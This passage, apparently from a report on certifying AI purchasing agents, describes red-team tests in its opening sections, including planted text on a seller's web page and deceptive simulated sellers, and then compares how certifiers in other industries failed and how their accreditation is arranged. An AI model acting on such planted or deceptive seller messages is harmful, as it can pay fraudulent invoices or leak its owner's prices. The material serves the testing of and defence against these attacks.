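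The tester should also record how far each attack got. In ORBIT, an agent scores 0 if it refuses to take part, 0.5 if it plans a harmful step but does not carry it out, and 1 if it acts. The average over all agents measures how far the attack spread. Suppose the research agent passes on a false claim, the coordinating agent drafts an invoice but does not send it, and the payment agent refuses, for an average of 0.5. After a model upgrade, the coordinating agent sends the invoice and the payment agent plans to pay it but does not. The average rises to 0.83, so the system has become weaker even though no money has left the account.

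This test measures only the damage after a compromise, so the prompt-injection tests have to estimate how likely a compromise is. This test also leaves out everyone outside the supplier's system.

### Simulating the sellers

Next, the tester plays the sellers' agents. A cooperative seller is a poor test, so the cast needs some difficult characters:

- a seller that repeats in every message that the pump company has already approved it
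- a seller that uses "authorised" to mean that the buyer has enough credit
- a seller that revises its quote just after a manager has approved it
- a seller that asks what its rivals charge
- an honest seller that writes badly and answers late

*WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents that belong to different users, is a good source of further ideas because its tasks include bargaining and trading. Its attackers use false market references, policy notes or evidence to try to influence the agent that closes a deal, and they ask agents to disclose private trading strategies.

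Simulated sellers are useful mainly because they stay the same. The certifier can repeat a test with the same sellers after a model upgrade and see what has changed. It can also vary one thing at a time, such as how often a seller repeats its claim.

However, the simulation covers only behaviour that the tester thought of. If the tester also builds the sellers on Model M, the sellers may phrase things in ways that Model M readily understands, and a misunderstanding that would be common with real sellers may never occur. Using several companies' models for the sellers reduces this problem. The tester still learns little about the market as a whole, because a handful of scripted sellers will not learn to keep prices high, as pricing agents can when they compete for a long time.

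### Joint tests in a shared environment

Some failures appear only when the real agents interact. In a joint test, the marketplace sets up a copy of itself with fake money, and suppliers and sellers connect the agents they actually use. Testers can then see how a seller's agent uses the term "authorised" instead of guessing. The test may also expose failures that no tester would have thought to script, such as two agents endlessly confirming each other's messages.

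Joint tests can also reveal timing failures. In ORBIT, agents take turns, which makes results easier to compare but probably hides failures that occur when two agents act at once, such as the purchase made on an outdated spending limit. A joint test can run in real time, with managers changing limits while their agents negotiate.

The host of a joint test has to combine the logs of all participants. When Microsoft Research attacked a network of agents to find its weaknesses, it observed that information can pass through chains of unaware agents, so no single agent's logs show where an attack began. A small share of the agents also became more cautious and limited how far attacks spread. The outcome of a joint test may therefore depend on who takes part, and the host should repeat it without the most careful participants.

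Joint tests are expensive, and their results go out of date quickly. Forty agents form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so the host can test only a sample. If each agent gets a new model three times a year, the group changes about every three days. Dishonest sellers will stay away or behave well during the test, so the host still has to plant dishonest ones. Honest companies may also hesitate to take part, because a competitor could learn how their agents negotiate.

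A yearly joint test on the marketplace would be useful to the pump company, but it could not replace the other two kinds of test, because the supplier needs an answer before each release and cannot wait for 39 other companies.

### The case for certifying the marketplace

Nobody can test every combination of agents, so a certifier could examine the environment where they interact. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include secure environments and protocols in their definition of multi-agent security. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and an environment such as a marketplace can enforce those rules.

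The main argument for certifying a marketplace's shared controls is that one certificate would be relevant to every pair of agents trading there. A marketplace with 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, all using the same message checks, identity checks and waiting period. The marketplace's software also changes less often than the agents do. Much of it is ordinary software, so a tester can send it 10,000 forged or malformed messages and expect it to reject every one.

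Some controls, such as price monitoring across all sellers, can exist only in the system where the agents interact. A certifier that examines only the agents cannot determine whether these controls work.

A marketplace can check who sent a message and whether it has the right form, but usually not whether it is true. The dishonest seller's hidden line was on a web page outside the marketplace, so even a perfect certificate for the marketplace would not have prevented the loss.

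Relying on one marketplace also concentrates the risk, because a flaw in its identity check exposes every trader at once, while a flaw in one agent harms its owner and perhaps a few partners. Traders who see the marketplace's certificate might test their own agents less carefully.

If the marketplace earns a percentage of each sale, it profits when prices stay high, so the certifier should verify its price monitoring. Strict rules can slow down legitimate trade. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this effect the multi-agent security tax, the term Peigné and colleagues used for the effect in their laboratory.

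Certifying platforms would not help a company whose agents deal with strangers by email, because there is no marketplace to certify on the open web. The same survey lists secure coordination at scale, without trusted agents or tightly controlled message channels, as an open problem.

### Making two certificates fit together

These objections are reasons to certify both the marketplace and the agents. The purchasing system's certificate should list the marketplace conditions it depends on, and the marketplace's certificate should guarantee each one. The examples here are invented.

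| The purchasing system assumes | The marketplace guarantees |
|---|---|
| Each message comes from the agent named as its sender | It rejects messages without a valid signature from a registered agent |
| A quote stays the same after both sides confirm it | It stores the confirmed version and refuses edits |
| The buyer can cancel within 24 hours | It makes no deal final before then |
| One seller cannot flood the buyer with messages | It delivers at most 100 messages an hour from one seller to one buyer |

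If a row has no entry on the right, the pump company knows that the supplier's test results may not hold on that marketplace.

Computer scientists have long reasoned about systems in terms of assumptions and guarantees, but this method works only for requirements that an assessor can judge from the record of a single run, such as "no payment goes to an unlisted account". McLean showed that noninterference and related properties cannot be judged this way, because they depend on what else the system could have done. For example, an assessor cannot tell from the log of one negotiation whether a seller could have worked out the pump company's highest acceptable price.

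The certifier therefore has to test secrecy on the connected system by comparing runs. It could hold 200 negotiations on a copy of the marketplace, half with a secret maximum of $150 for a seal and half with $170. An analyst who sees only the seller's side then guesses which maximum applied in each negotiation. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the negotiation reveals the maximum. A buyer with a higher maximum will accept higher prices, so some difference is unavoidable, and the scheme owner has to decide how much the seller may learn.

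## How certifiers have failed in other industries and what corrected them

All of these tests depend on a certifier that runs them properly and reports the results truthfully. If the supplier of the purchasing system chooses and pays its certifier, a certifier known to be strict may lose business. Other industries have used the same arrangement for decades, and researchers have measured how well it works in a few of them.

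### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order made heavily polluting factories hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, but the rules were otherwise strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their approval every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its approval.

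Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Under the old system factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was too little to cover the required measurements at most of them.
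- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat some of the auditors' readings under the old system. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors reported 73% of their dust readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

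Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Better auditors signing up could not be the only reason, because audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while only 14% of repeat readings fell there.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose electricity the regulator was most likely to cut off. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report had serious consequences.

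Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Two non-randomised comparisons offer clues. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, and audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at factories under the old system. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeat the readings might begin to collude with the auditors. A tentative estimate puts the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

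### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, with far more money at stake. A bank that bundled home loans into a security paid an agency to grade how likely investors were to be repaid, with AAA as the best grade. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, began in July 2007 to downgrade the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage-related securities to junk. The three largest agencies had increased their yearly revenue from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products of this kind.

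Besides payment by the bank, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blames inaccurate models, competition for market share, and too few staff and resources to rate securities and monitor them afterwards. The law added pressure because it required some banks and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so these investors wanted as many of them as possible.

Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence on whether payment affects ratings. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

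The rating agencies failed even though they were few, famous and dependent on their reputations. Their failure is evidence against the usual defence of client payment, which is that a certifier needs a good name and will protect it. The case also offers no proven remedy. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did little to change who pays. The Senate panel suggested that the US securities regulator rank agencies by the accuracy of their past ratings, which would at least give buyers a way to compare them.

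### Website trust seals

A lenient certifier can also attract the wrong customers. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. A seal is good news for a visitor only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

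Trustworthy sites must be more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. Equivalently, sites with the seal must be trustworthy more often than sites without it, and Edelman could check that.

The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, gave each one a new email address and counted the resulting junk mail. The software also installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. Sites that offer downloads or have web forms can fail such tests in more ways, but TRUSTe sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites of that kind.

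Economists call this adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous shop does, so if the checks are easy to pass, dubious sites have the strongest reason to apply. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices, and it earned a fee only when it issued a certificate. Between January 2003 and the study, it received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

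The share of TRUSTe members that were untrustworthy also grew, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% figure covers only members that were among the popular sites.) The trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. It fits TRUSTe's history, since reputable companies founded the programme and more controversial sites joined later.

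TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Errors that affected all sites equally would not explain why TRUSTe's members did worse. The study discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not limit junk mail or bundled spyware, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. In that case, the certifier applied its rules correctly, but the seal did not mean what visitors thought.

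BBBOnLine, a competing seal programme, examined applicants more thoroughly and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the study (about 1%) were untrustworthy, but the sample was too small to be confident that its members were safer than average. BBBOnLine also had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for careless certificates and publishing the complaints against certified sites, but does not test either idea.

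### Fake products with an ENERGY STAR label

ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, mostly relied on manufacturers' own claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and applied for the label for 20 fictitious products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

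One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. Officials questioned the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on their list, but they accepted an email from the fake manufacturer confirming the figure.

Only four of the 20 applications needed confirmation from an outside organisation, and both rejections were among those four. Outside evidence helped only when someone confirmed it with its source. For a ventilating fan, officials contacted the institute that had supposedly tested it and learned that it had not. For an air cleaner, GAO left the space for a safety file number blank and stated by email that the product met the standard. Nobody checked with the laboratory, and the air cleaner got its label.

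The two agencies that ran Energy Star agreed on reforms in September 2009, before GAO published its findings. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) describes the system that began in January 2011, in which an accredited laboratory tests each product and an accredited certification body reviews the results. The certification bodies also take products from shops and warehouses for retesting, and the manufacturer may not choose the sample.

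Repeat testing rose sharply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which leads the programme, tested 244 models between 2002 and 2009. In 2023 alone, certification bodies retested 1,218, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). EPA put the compliance rate at 94% and removed the label from 74 models, 45 of them lighting products. The 94% rate does not apply to all labelled products, because EPA nominates up to half of the models for retesting and only the rest are chosen at random. It also can't be compared with GAO's 15 out of 20, which measured how easily a fake product could enter the programme.

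The reform left some conflicts of interest in place. Manufacturers still pay for the retests, according to EPA's *Verification Testing of Products*, and each certification body retests products that it certified itself, so a failed retest may expose the certification body's own mistake. EPA's nominations help because the certification body cannot avoid retesting the products that EPA suspects. Some manufacturers also told GAO that they might participate less because of the cost.

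### The dispute over Delve's SOC 2 reports

Delve, a start-up at the centre of a current dispute, uses AI agents to collect evidence for SOC 2 reports. It told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers (*The Delve Scandal*). In March, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of selling fake compliance (*Delve*). DeepDelver claims to work for one of Delve's clients and relies on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to confidential audit reports.

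IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises accusations that audit conclusions existed before the period under review had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective although evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing. Delve denies this, saying that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that its allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. In May, *The Delve Scandal* (2026), from the law firm Jackson Lewis, still described the claims as allegations.

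The dispute therefore doesn't show how often SOC 2 reports are wrong, but it does suggest some simple checks for the pump company. The company can compare the date of the auditor's opinion with the end of the period the report covers. It can also use the kind of check that exposed GAO's imaginary fan, by contacting the auditor through details it has found itself and asking whether the firm issued the report and who collected the evidence.

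### Five causes and the evidence for each remedy

These cases have five separate causes. A certifier can suffer from several at once, as TRUSTe did.

| Cause | Clearest case | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client pays | Credit ratings | A fixed fee from a central pool | The Gujarat trial, but only as part of a package |
| The client chooses the certifier | Gujarat's old system | Random assignment | The same package |
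| Weak applicants want the seal most | TRUSTe | Stricter checks before certification | One comparison with BBBOnLine, too small to settle the matter |
| The certifier relies on paperwork | ENERGY STAR before 2011 | Independent tests, and confirmation from whoever ran them | One programme without a control group |
| Nobody repeats the checks | Gujarat's old system | Unannounced repeat tests by someone else | The Gujarat package, and the later practice of ENERGY STAR |

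Only the Gujarat package as a whole has experimental support, so a scheme owner that adopts one part of it may not get the full effect. Duflo and colleagues explain why the parts probably depend on one another. If an auditor gets a higher fee but nobody repeats its readings, it can keep the money and skip the work. If someone repeats the readings but factories choose their auditors, auditors can still attract customers by being known as lenient. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

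ENERGY STAR shows that a programme can detect bad products while manufacturers still pay for certification. But nobody has compared it with a version in which manufacturers don't pay, so it can't show that payment is harmless.

### Assigning and paying certifiers of AI agents

Random assignment of auditors would be harder to introduce for agents than it was in Gujarat. A factory that refused an audit there risked closure, whereas a supplier of agents can switch to a programme that lets it choose its auditor. A scheme owner could require random assignment only if customers valued its certificate enough to keep suppliers from leaving. A large customer or a marketplace could also make it a condition of doing business.

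Assigning certifiers also requires having several competent ones available. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they measured the same pollutants with standard methods. Skilled testers of agents are scarce, and each has to learn how a system works before attacking it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this learning takes a lot of effort. For the purchasing system, it would make sense to assign a certifier for two years and then switch to a different one.

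A central fee is easier to arrange. Every supplier could pay the scheme owner based on the number of agents and tools in its system, and the scheme owner could pay the certifier the same amount whether the system passes or fails. The fee has to cover a proper test. If testing the purchasing system properly takes 40 days and the fee covers 15, the certifier has a reason to write many variants of a few old attacks. Where the scheme owner also tests agents itself, as AIUC does, someone else would have to handle the money and the repeat tests.

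### Repeating tests on a product that changes

Repeat tests look like the most useful remedy for agents, but they need some adapting. A refrigerator on a shop shelf is usually the same model that the laboratory tested, whereas an agent may be running on a new language model a month after certification. If the agent then fails a repeat test, the certifier may have done poor work or the supplier may have changed the system.

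The certifier should keep a frozen copy of the certified version, so that a second team can test both that copy and the version now on sale. Suppose the certifier reported no failures in 299 trials, and the second team repeats the same trials on the frozen copy and finds 15. If the system's true failure rate is 5% and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials is less than one in four million, so the certifier would have to explain its report. If the frozen copy passes and the current version fails, the supplier's changes are the likely cause. The frozen copy can be tested only while the model's provider still offers the old version of the model.

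Two honest teams measuring emissions from the same factory chimney should get similar readings, but two honest teams running adaptive attacks may get very different results because one had a better idea or knew about a newer method. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would therefore suit the fixed set of attacks but be unfair for the adaptive test. For the adaptive test, the second team could instead check the records to see whether the testers worked the number of days they reported and tried attacks that really differed.

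Random repeat assessments are also less likely to catch a dishonest certifier that has issued few certificates. If a second team repeats a random 20% of a certifier's assessments and would recognise any false report, a certifier that falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8^10), while one that falsifies two has a 36% chance. In a young programme, where each certifier has only a few clients, the scheme owner should repeat perhaps half of the assessments, which would raise that 36% to 75%.

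### Testing what customers actually buy

The second team should get the current version the way a customer would, much as ENERGY STAR's testers take products from shops. It can open an ordinary account under an inconspicuous company name, because a supplier that recognised the tester could switch that account to a stronger model or tighter limits. GAO's 2010 report raises a similar concern about energy tests, citing findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate them. The second team must still keep its attacks inside its own account and away from real sellers.

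Edelman's comparison would work well for AI agents because it doesn't require the certifier's cooperation. Someone could run the same planted texts against certified and uncertified purchasing agents with similar tools and permissions. If the certified agents are no more resistant, buyers can't use the certificate to judge that risk. The main obstacle is the small number of products. The study would need about 700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 2.5% and 5.4%. With a few dozen products, it would be better to compare how often attacks succeed on each one.

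Buyers should also be cautious about a good early record. The first companies to certify their agents may be unusually careful, as TRUSTe's first members seem to have been, and later applicants may be less so. The scheme owner should repeat the comparison every year and publish the results, including how many applicants it rejected.

If insurers, marketplaces or laws start to require certificates, suppliers will need one to sell at all, and certifiers will face pressure to pass them, as rating agencies faced pressure to give high ratings when investors had to hold highly rated assets. Repeat tests and a central fee should be in place before that happens, because suppliers that depend on an easy certificate will oppose them afterwards.

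## Who could accredit the certifiers of AI agents

Repeat tests and a central fee only work if somebody can impose them on certifiers and remove those that do careless work. In most industries, accreditation bodies can at least remove certifiers. No outside body oversees the audits that firms carry out against AIUC-1. As Zeltser points out, AIUC approves these firms itself, on its own authority.

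### How accreditation normally works

Most countries have an accreditation body that follows ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for such bodies. It assesses certifiers and laboratories against other standards, depending on the kind of work they do:

| Standard | Who must meet it | What that body could do for the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certify how the supplier manages AI |
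| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certify the three connected agents |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Plant hostile texts and report how many succeed |

To accredit a certifier, the accreditation body reads its procedures, visits its office and sends an assessor to watch its auditors work at a client. This last step is called a witness audit. The accreditation body returns at least every two years and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

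Accreditation bodies also examine one another. Those that pass sign an agreement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a German buyer can rely on a certifier that India's accreditation body has approved. Global Accreditation Cooperation now runs this arrangement.

An accreditation applies only to the work it names. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water is not accredited to test toys, even if it would test them well. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* says that the company's accreditation from Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, confirms that it is competent and impartial to certify "against a specific standard".

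ISO/IEC 17065 also forbids a certifier to help design or build the products it certifies. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) reports that AIUC helps applicants before testing them, including with "technical implementation". If AIUC applied for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, an assessor would have to decide whether that help goes beyond explaining the requirements. AIUC might have to leave that help to another firm.

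### ISO/IEC 42006 and skill in testing agents

ISO/IEC 42006 is the existing standard that comes closest to covering certifiers of AI. ISO (2025) released it in July 2025 to supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It requires certifiers to have auditors who know how organisations develop and use AI, and to allow enough time for each audit.

Accreditation bodies have taken up this work quickly. Sensiba reports that the American body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. India's accreditation body, NABCB, issued its own criteria in January 2026, which allow for other AI management system standards that meet its recognition policy (NABCB, 2026). Accreditors therefore don't have to wait for a specialised international standard before they start accrediting certifiers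 of agents.

But a certifier can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42006 without knowing how to attack an agent, because its job is to certify management systems. Its auditor must confirm that the supplier of the purchasing system tests for prompt injection, but need not recognise that those tests use attacks from 2024. Sensiba, which is accredited by ANAB for ISO/IEC 42001 and also sells AIUC-1 audits, acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

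Buyers can easily miss this distinction. On its page about AIUC-1 certification, BSI mentions its accreditation by three bodies (ANAB, the Dutch RvA and the British UKAS). It specifies that these accreditations are for ISO/IEC 42001, but a hurried buyer may well conclude that the three bodies have checked how BSI audits agents.

### AIUC's roles and the conflicts between them

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's founders present standards, audits and insurance as parts of one strategy to speed up AI adoption.

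According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman objects that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC writes the standard, and it attracts more applicants if the requirements are easy to meet. It also tests the applicants, so it judges repairs that its own staff helped with. If it fails an applicant, it may lose a certification client and an insurance client at once. The audit firms need AIUC's approval, which gives them a reason not to criticise its tests.

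Zeltser adds that suppliers choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business, and compares the arrangement with the credit ratings that banks paid for before 2008. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive Rune Kvist, describes AIUC's standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings.

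AIUC assesses audit firms' work before fully approving them. According to Sensiba, a firm gets provisional approval while a witness audit is under way and full approval once it has completed that audit to AIUC's standards. National accreditation bodies use the same method. However, nobody assesses AIUC this way, although its own tests provide the most important evidence about an agent's behaviour.

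### Whether AIUC bears the losses

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. Unlike rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors when AAA securities failed, a certifier that pays for its mistakes would want to find them. This argument holds only to the extent that AIUC actually bears the losses.

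*AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security tests, gives reason to doubt that AIUC has an insurer's full incentive to keep claims low. Citing media reports, it says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on claims being low. Insurance is also a separate purchase, so a supplier can have the certificate without a policy.

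| Kind of loss | Who pays | What AIUC loses |
|---|---|---|
| The certified agent has no policy | The supplier or its customers | Reputation |
| The policy excludes the loss | The supplier or its customers | Reputation |
| The policy covers the loss | The licensed insurer | Reputation and perhaps some commission |
| The loss exceeds the policy's limit | The insurer up to the limit, then the supplier or its customers | No more commission than for a loss at the limit |

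The exclusions could matter for an agent like the payment agent. The first policy backed by AIUC-1, for the voice company ElevenLabs, covers financial losses from invented facts and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest. The dishonest seller's invoice fits neither description well, because the research agent accurately repeated a false statement it had read. If the supplier bought the same cover, the insurer might refuse the $4,800 claim, or the amount might be below the deductible.

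The limits are high enough for most failures of a single agent. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* puts the maximum at $50 million per policy. AIUC could hardly have paid a claim that large from the $15 million with which it launched in July 2025, a figure that *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) also reports. Some losses from AI are much larger. S&P Global mentions the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025. That dispute was about pirated books, not an agent's actions, but it shows that a claim covering many people can far exceed $50 million.

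An invented example shows how weak the incentive could be. Suppose 100 suppliers each pay a premium of $100,000, or $10 million in total. AIUC gets a 15% commission of $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 bonus if claims stay low. It then relaxes its tests. Twenty more suppliers apply and pay $50,000 each for certification, but the weaker tests lead to an extra $5 million in claims, which the insurer loses. AIUC gains $1 million in certification fees and loses its $500,000 bonus, so it is $500,000 better off.

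The insurer would eventually notice and could end the arrangement, and AIUC would then lose its whole commission. This is probably the best version of AIUC's argument, since an insurer with millions at stake has the motive and the skill to check the tests. Large insurers are already wary of AI. S&P Global cites a Financial Times report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for it. However, an insurer learns from claims, which may arrive years after a certificate is issued.

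AIUC could make its reply much stronger by keeping a fixed share of every loss. With a 20% share, the relaxed tests in the example would cost it $1 million in claims as well as the $500,000 bonus, so relaxing them would no longer be profitable. It could also publish that share, the policy's exclusions and the proportion of certified agents that have insurance. Even then, AIUC would have little reason to worry about harm to outsiders who cannot claim, such as a rival seller whose confidential prices leak.

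### What the AICPA agreement changes

The partnership that Bramwell reported in October brings in accountants who already have outside oversight, but apparently only for the SOC 2 half. State boards license them, and other accountants review their work.

AIUC seems to have kept the power to approve auditors for the AIUC-1 half. It had already given Sensiba provisional approval, and Sensiba announced its full AIUC-1 accreditation on 4 November, sixteen days after the partnership became public. Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Schellman are in the same group of auditors.

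The partners still have time to change this before the full launch in early 2027. The most useful change would be to let the AICPA's reviewers read the AIUC-1 audit file together with the SOC 2 file. They could then check the auditor's evidence, though not the attacks that AIUC runs itself.

### Six candidates compared

No existing body has everything it would need to accredit the certifiers of AI agents. An accreditor needs authority that certifiers accept, staff who understand attacks, funding that doesn't depend on being lenient, and the power to withdraw accreditation. If suppliers sell abroad, other countries also have to recognise its decisions.

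| Candidate | Source of authority | Skill in testing agents | Funding | Power to withdraw approval | Recognition abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation bodies | Law in the EU, mainly market acceptance in the US | Limited, but they can hire experts | Fees from certifiers | Yes | Wide, through mutual agreements |
| Scheme owners | Contracts with auditors | High for their own tests | Fees from suppliers or auditors | Yes, for their own scheme | As far as buyers know the scheme |
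| AICPA and state boards | Licensing laws and professional rules | Limited | Mostly members' and licence fees | Yes, over members and licences | Mainly American |
| CREST | Membership rules | High for ordinary software, less certain for agents | Members' fees | Yes, through its disciplinary process | Members in many countries, but no general agreement between governments |
| Authorities under the EU AI Act | Law | Varies by country | Public money and fees | Yes | The whole EU |
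| A new dedicated body | A new law or an agreement among buyers | Depends on whom it hires | A levy, if its founders agree on one | Depends on its founding rules | None at first |

### National accreditation bodies

Existing accreditation bodies such as ANAB and UKAS would need the fewest new rules. They could accredit a certifier of agents under ISO/IEC 17065 and its laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. If AIUC applied for accreditation, it could keep writing the standard, but the accreditation body would examine its tests, its advice to applicants, its links to insurance and its supervision of audit firms.

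An accreditor's staff may know how to inspect a certifier's records but not how to hijack an agent. They might confirm that each tester had a training certificate and each attack had a file number, but miss that all 5,000 attacks were variants of the same 50. Accreditation bodies face this problem in every specialised field and deal with it by hiring technical experts for individual assessments. Experts on agents are scarce, but one accreditor needs far fewer of them than all its certifiers together and can share them with accreditors in other countries.

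Certifiers also pay the body that accredits them, so accreditors have the same conflict of interest as certifiers. In the EU, each country has at most one national accreditation body, and these bodies are not allowed to compete, so a certifier cannot choose a more lenient one at home. American certifiers can choose among several accreditors, and the main safeguard there is that other accreditors may refuse to recognise a lax one.

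### Scheme owners

Other bodies besides AIUC approve their own auditors. The International Business Aviation Council (IBAC) runs a safety programme for companies that service business aircraft on the ground. According to IBAC, it accredits the auditors, requires continuing education and makes them renew their accreditation every 24 months. The companies choose and pay their auditors, often basing the choice on experience, cost and schedule.

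The case for this model is that the scheme owner knows its requirements best and can act fast. If a new kind of attack appeared in March, AIUC could require all its auditors to learn about it by April, while an international standard might take years to change. But a scheme owner also wants its programme to grow, and it would lose money and reputation by admitting that one of its auditors had passed fifty unsafe agents.

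The aerospace industry has partly separated these interests. Its international quality group recognises independent organisations that approve individual auditors. One of them, Probitas Authentication, operates under an affiliate of the engineering society SAE International and applies the industry's requirements for auditors, according to its *FAQs*. AIUC could copy this by writing the rules for auditors and letting another organisation decide who meets them. AIUC's own testers would still have no overseer, and the change would help only if the approving organisation didn't depend on AIUC for most of its income.

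### The AICPA and other professional bodies

Accountants can lose their licence, which is a more serious threat than losing access to one programme. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that this licensing system and the profession's independence rules make accountants well suited to evaluating AI systems. The AICPA, which owns the magazine, has an obvious interest in the argument.

Recent experience with SOC 2 gives reason for caution. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes reports that firms often sign within days or weeks, and warns that accountants who accept unrealistic deadlines may compromise their independence. The AICPA has since told its peer reviewers that a firm's SOC 2 engagements do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical, according to Journal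 of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Oversight missed problems for a while, but the profession had reviewers who could apply the new guidance and state boards to which anyone can report a firm.

A reviewer could easily apply the same check to agents by comparing ten test plans from one certifier. If a purchasing system and a customer-service chatbot received the same attacks, the certifier probably did not study either.

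A reviewer with an accounting background can spot copied work but may not recognise a weak attack. *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA and its sister organisation CIMA appointed Pawlicki on 2 December to lead AI alignment and coordination. To accredit testers, the AICPA would also need technical staff, or a partner with no stake in the results.

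### CREST and other testers' associations

CREST accredits companies that do penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a client's software with permission. Its assessors would therefore start with more relevant experience than accountants. Dissatisfied clients can also complain to CREST, which can discipline its members.

CREST's new scheme from July 2026 is an optional module for companies that use AI in their own penetration tests and want to show that they govern it responsibly (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). It does not provide the missing accreditation for agent testers, since a company could earn it by using AI to scan ordinary websites without ever testing an agent, and a company skilled at attacking agents by hand might have no reason to apply.

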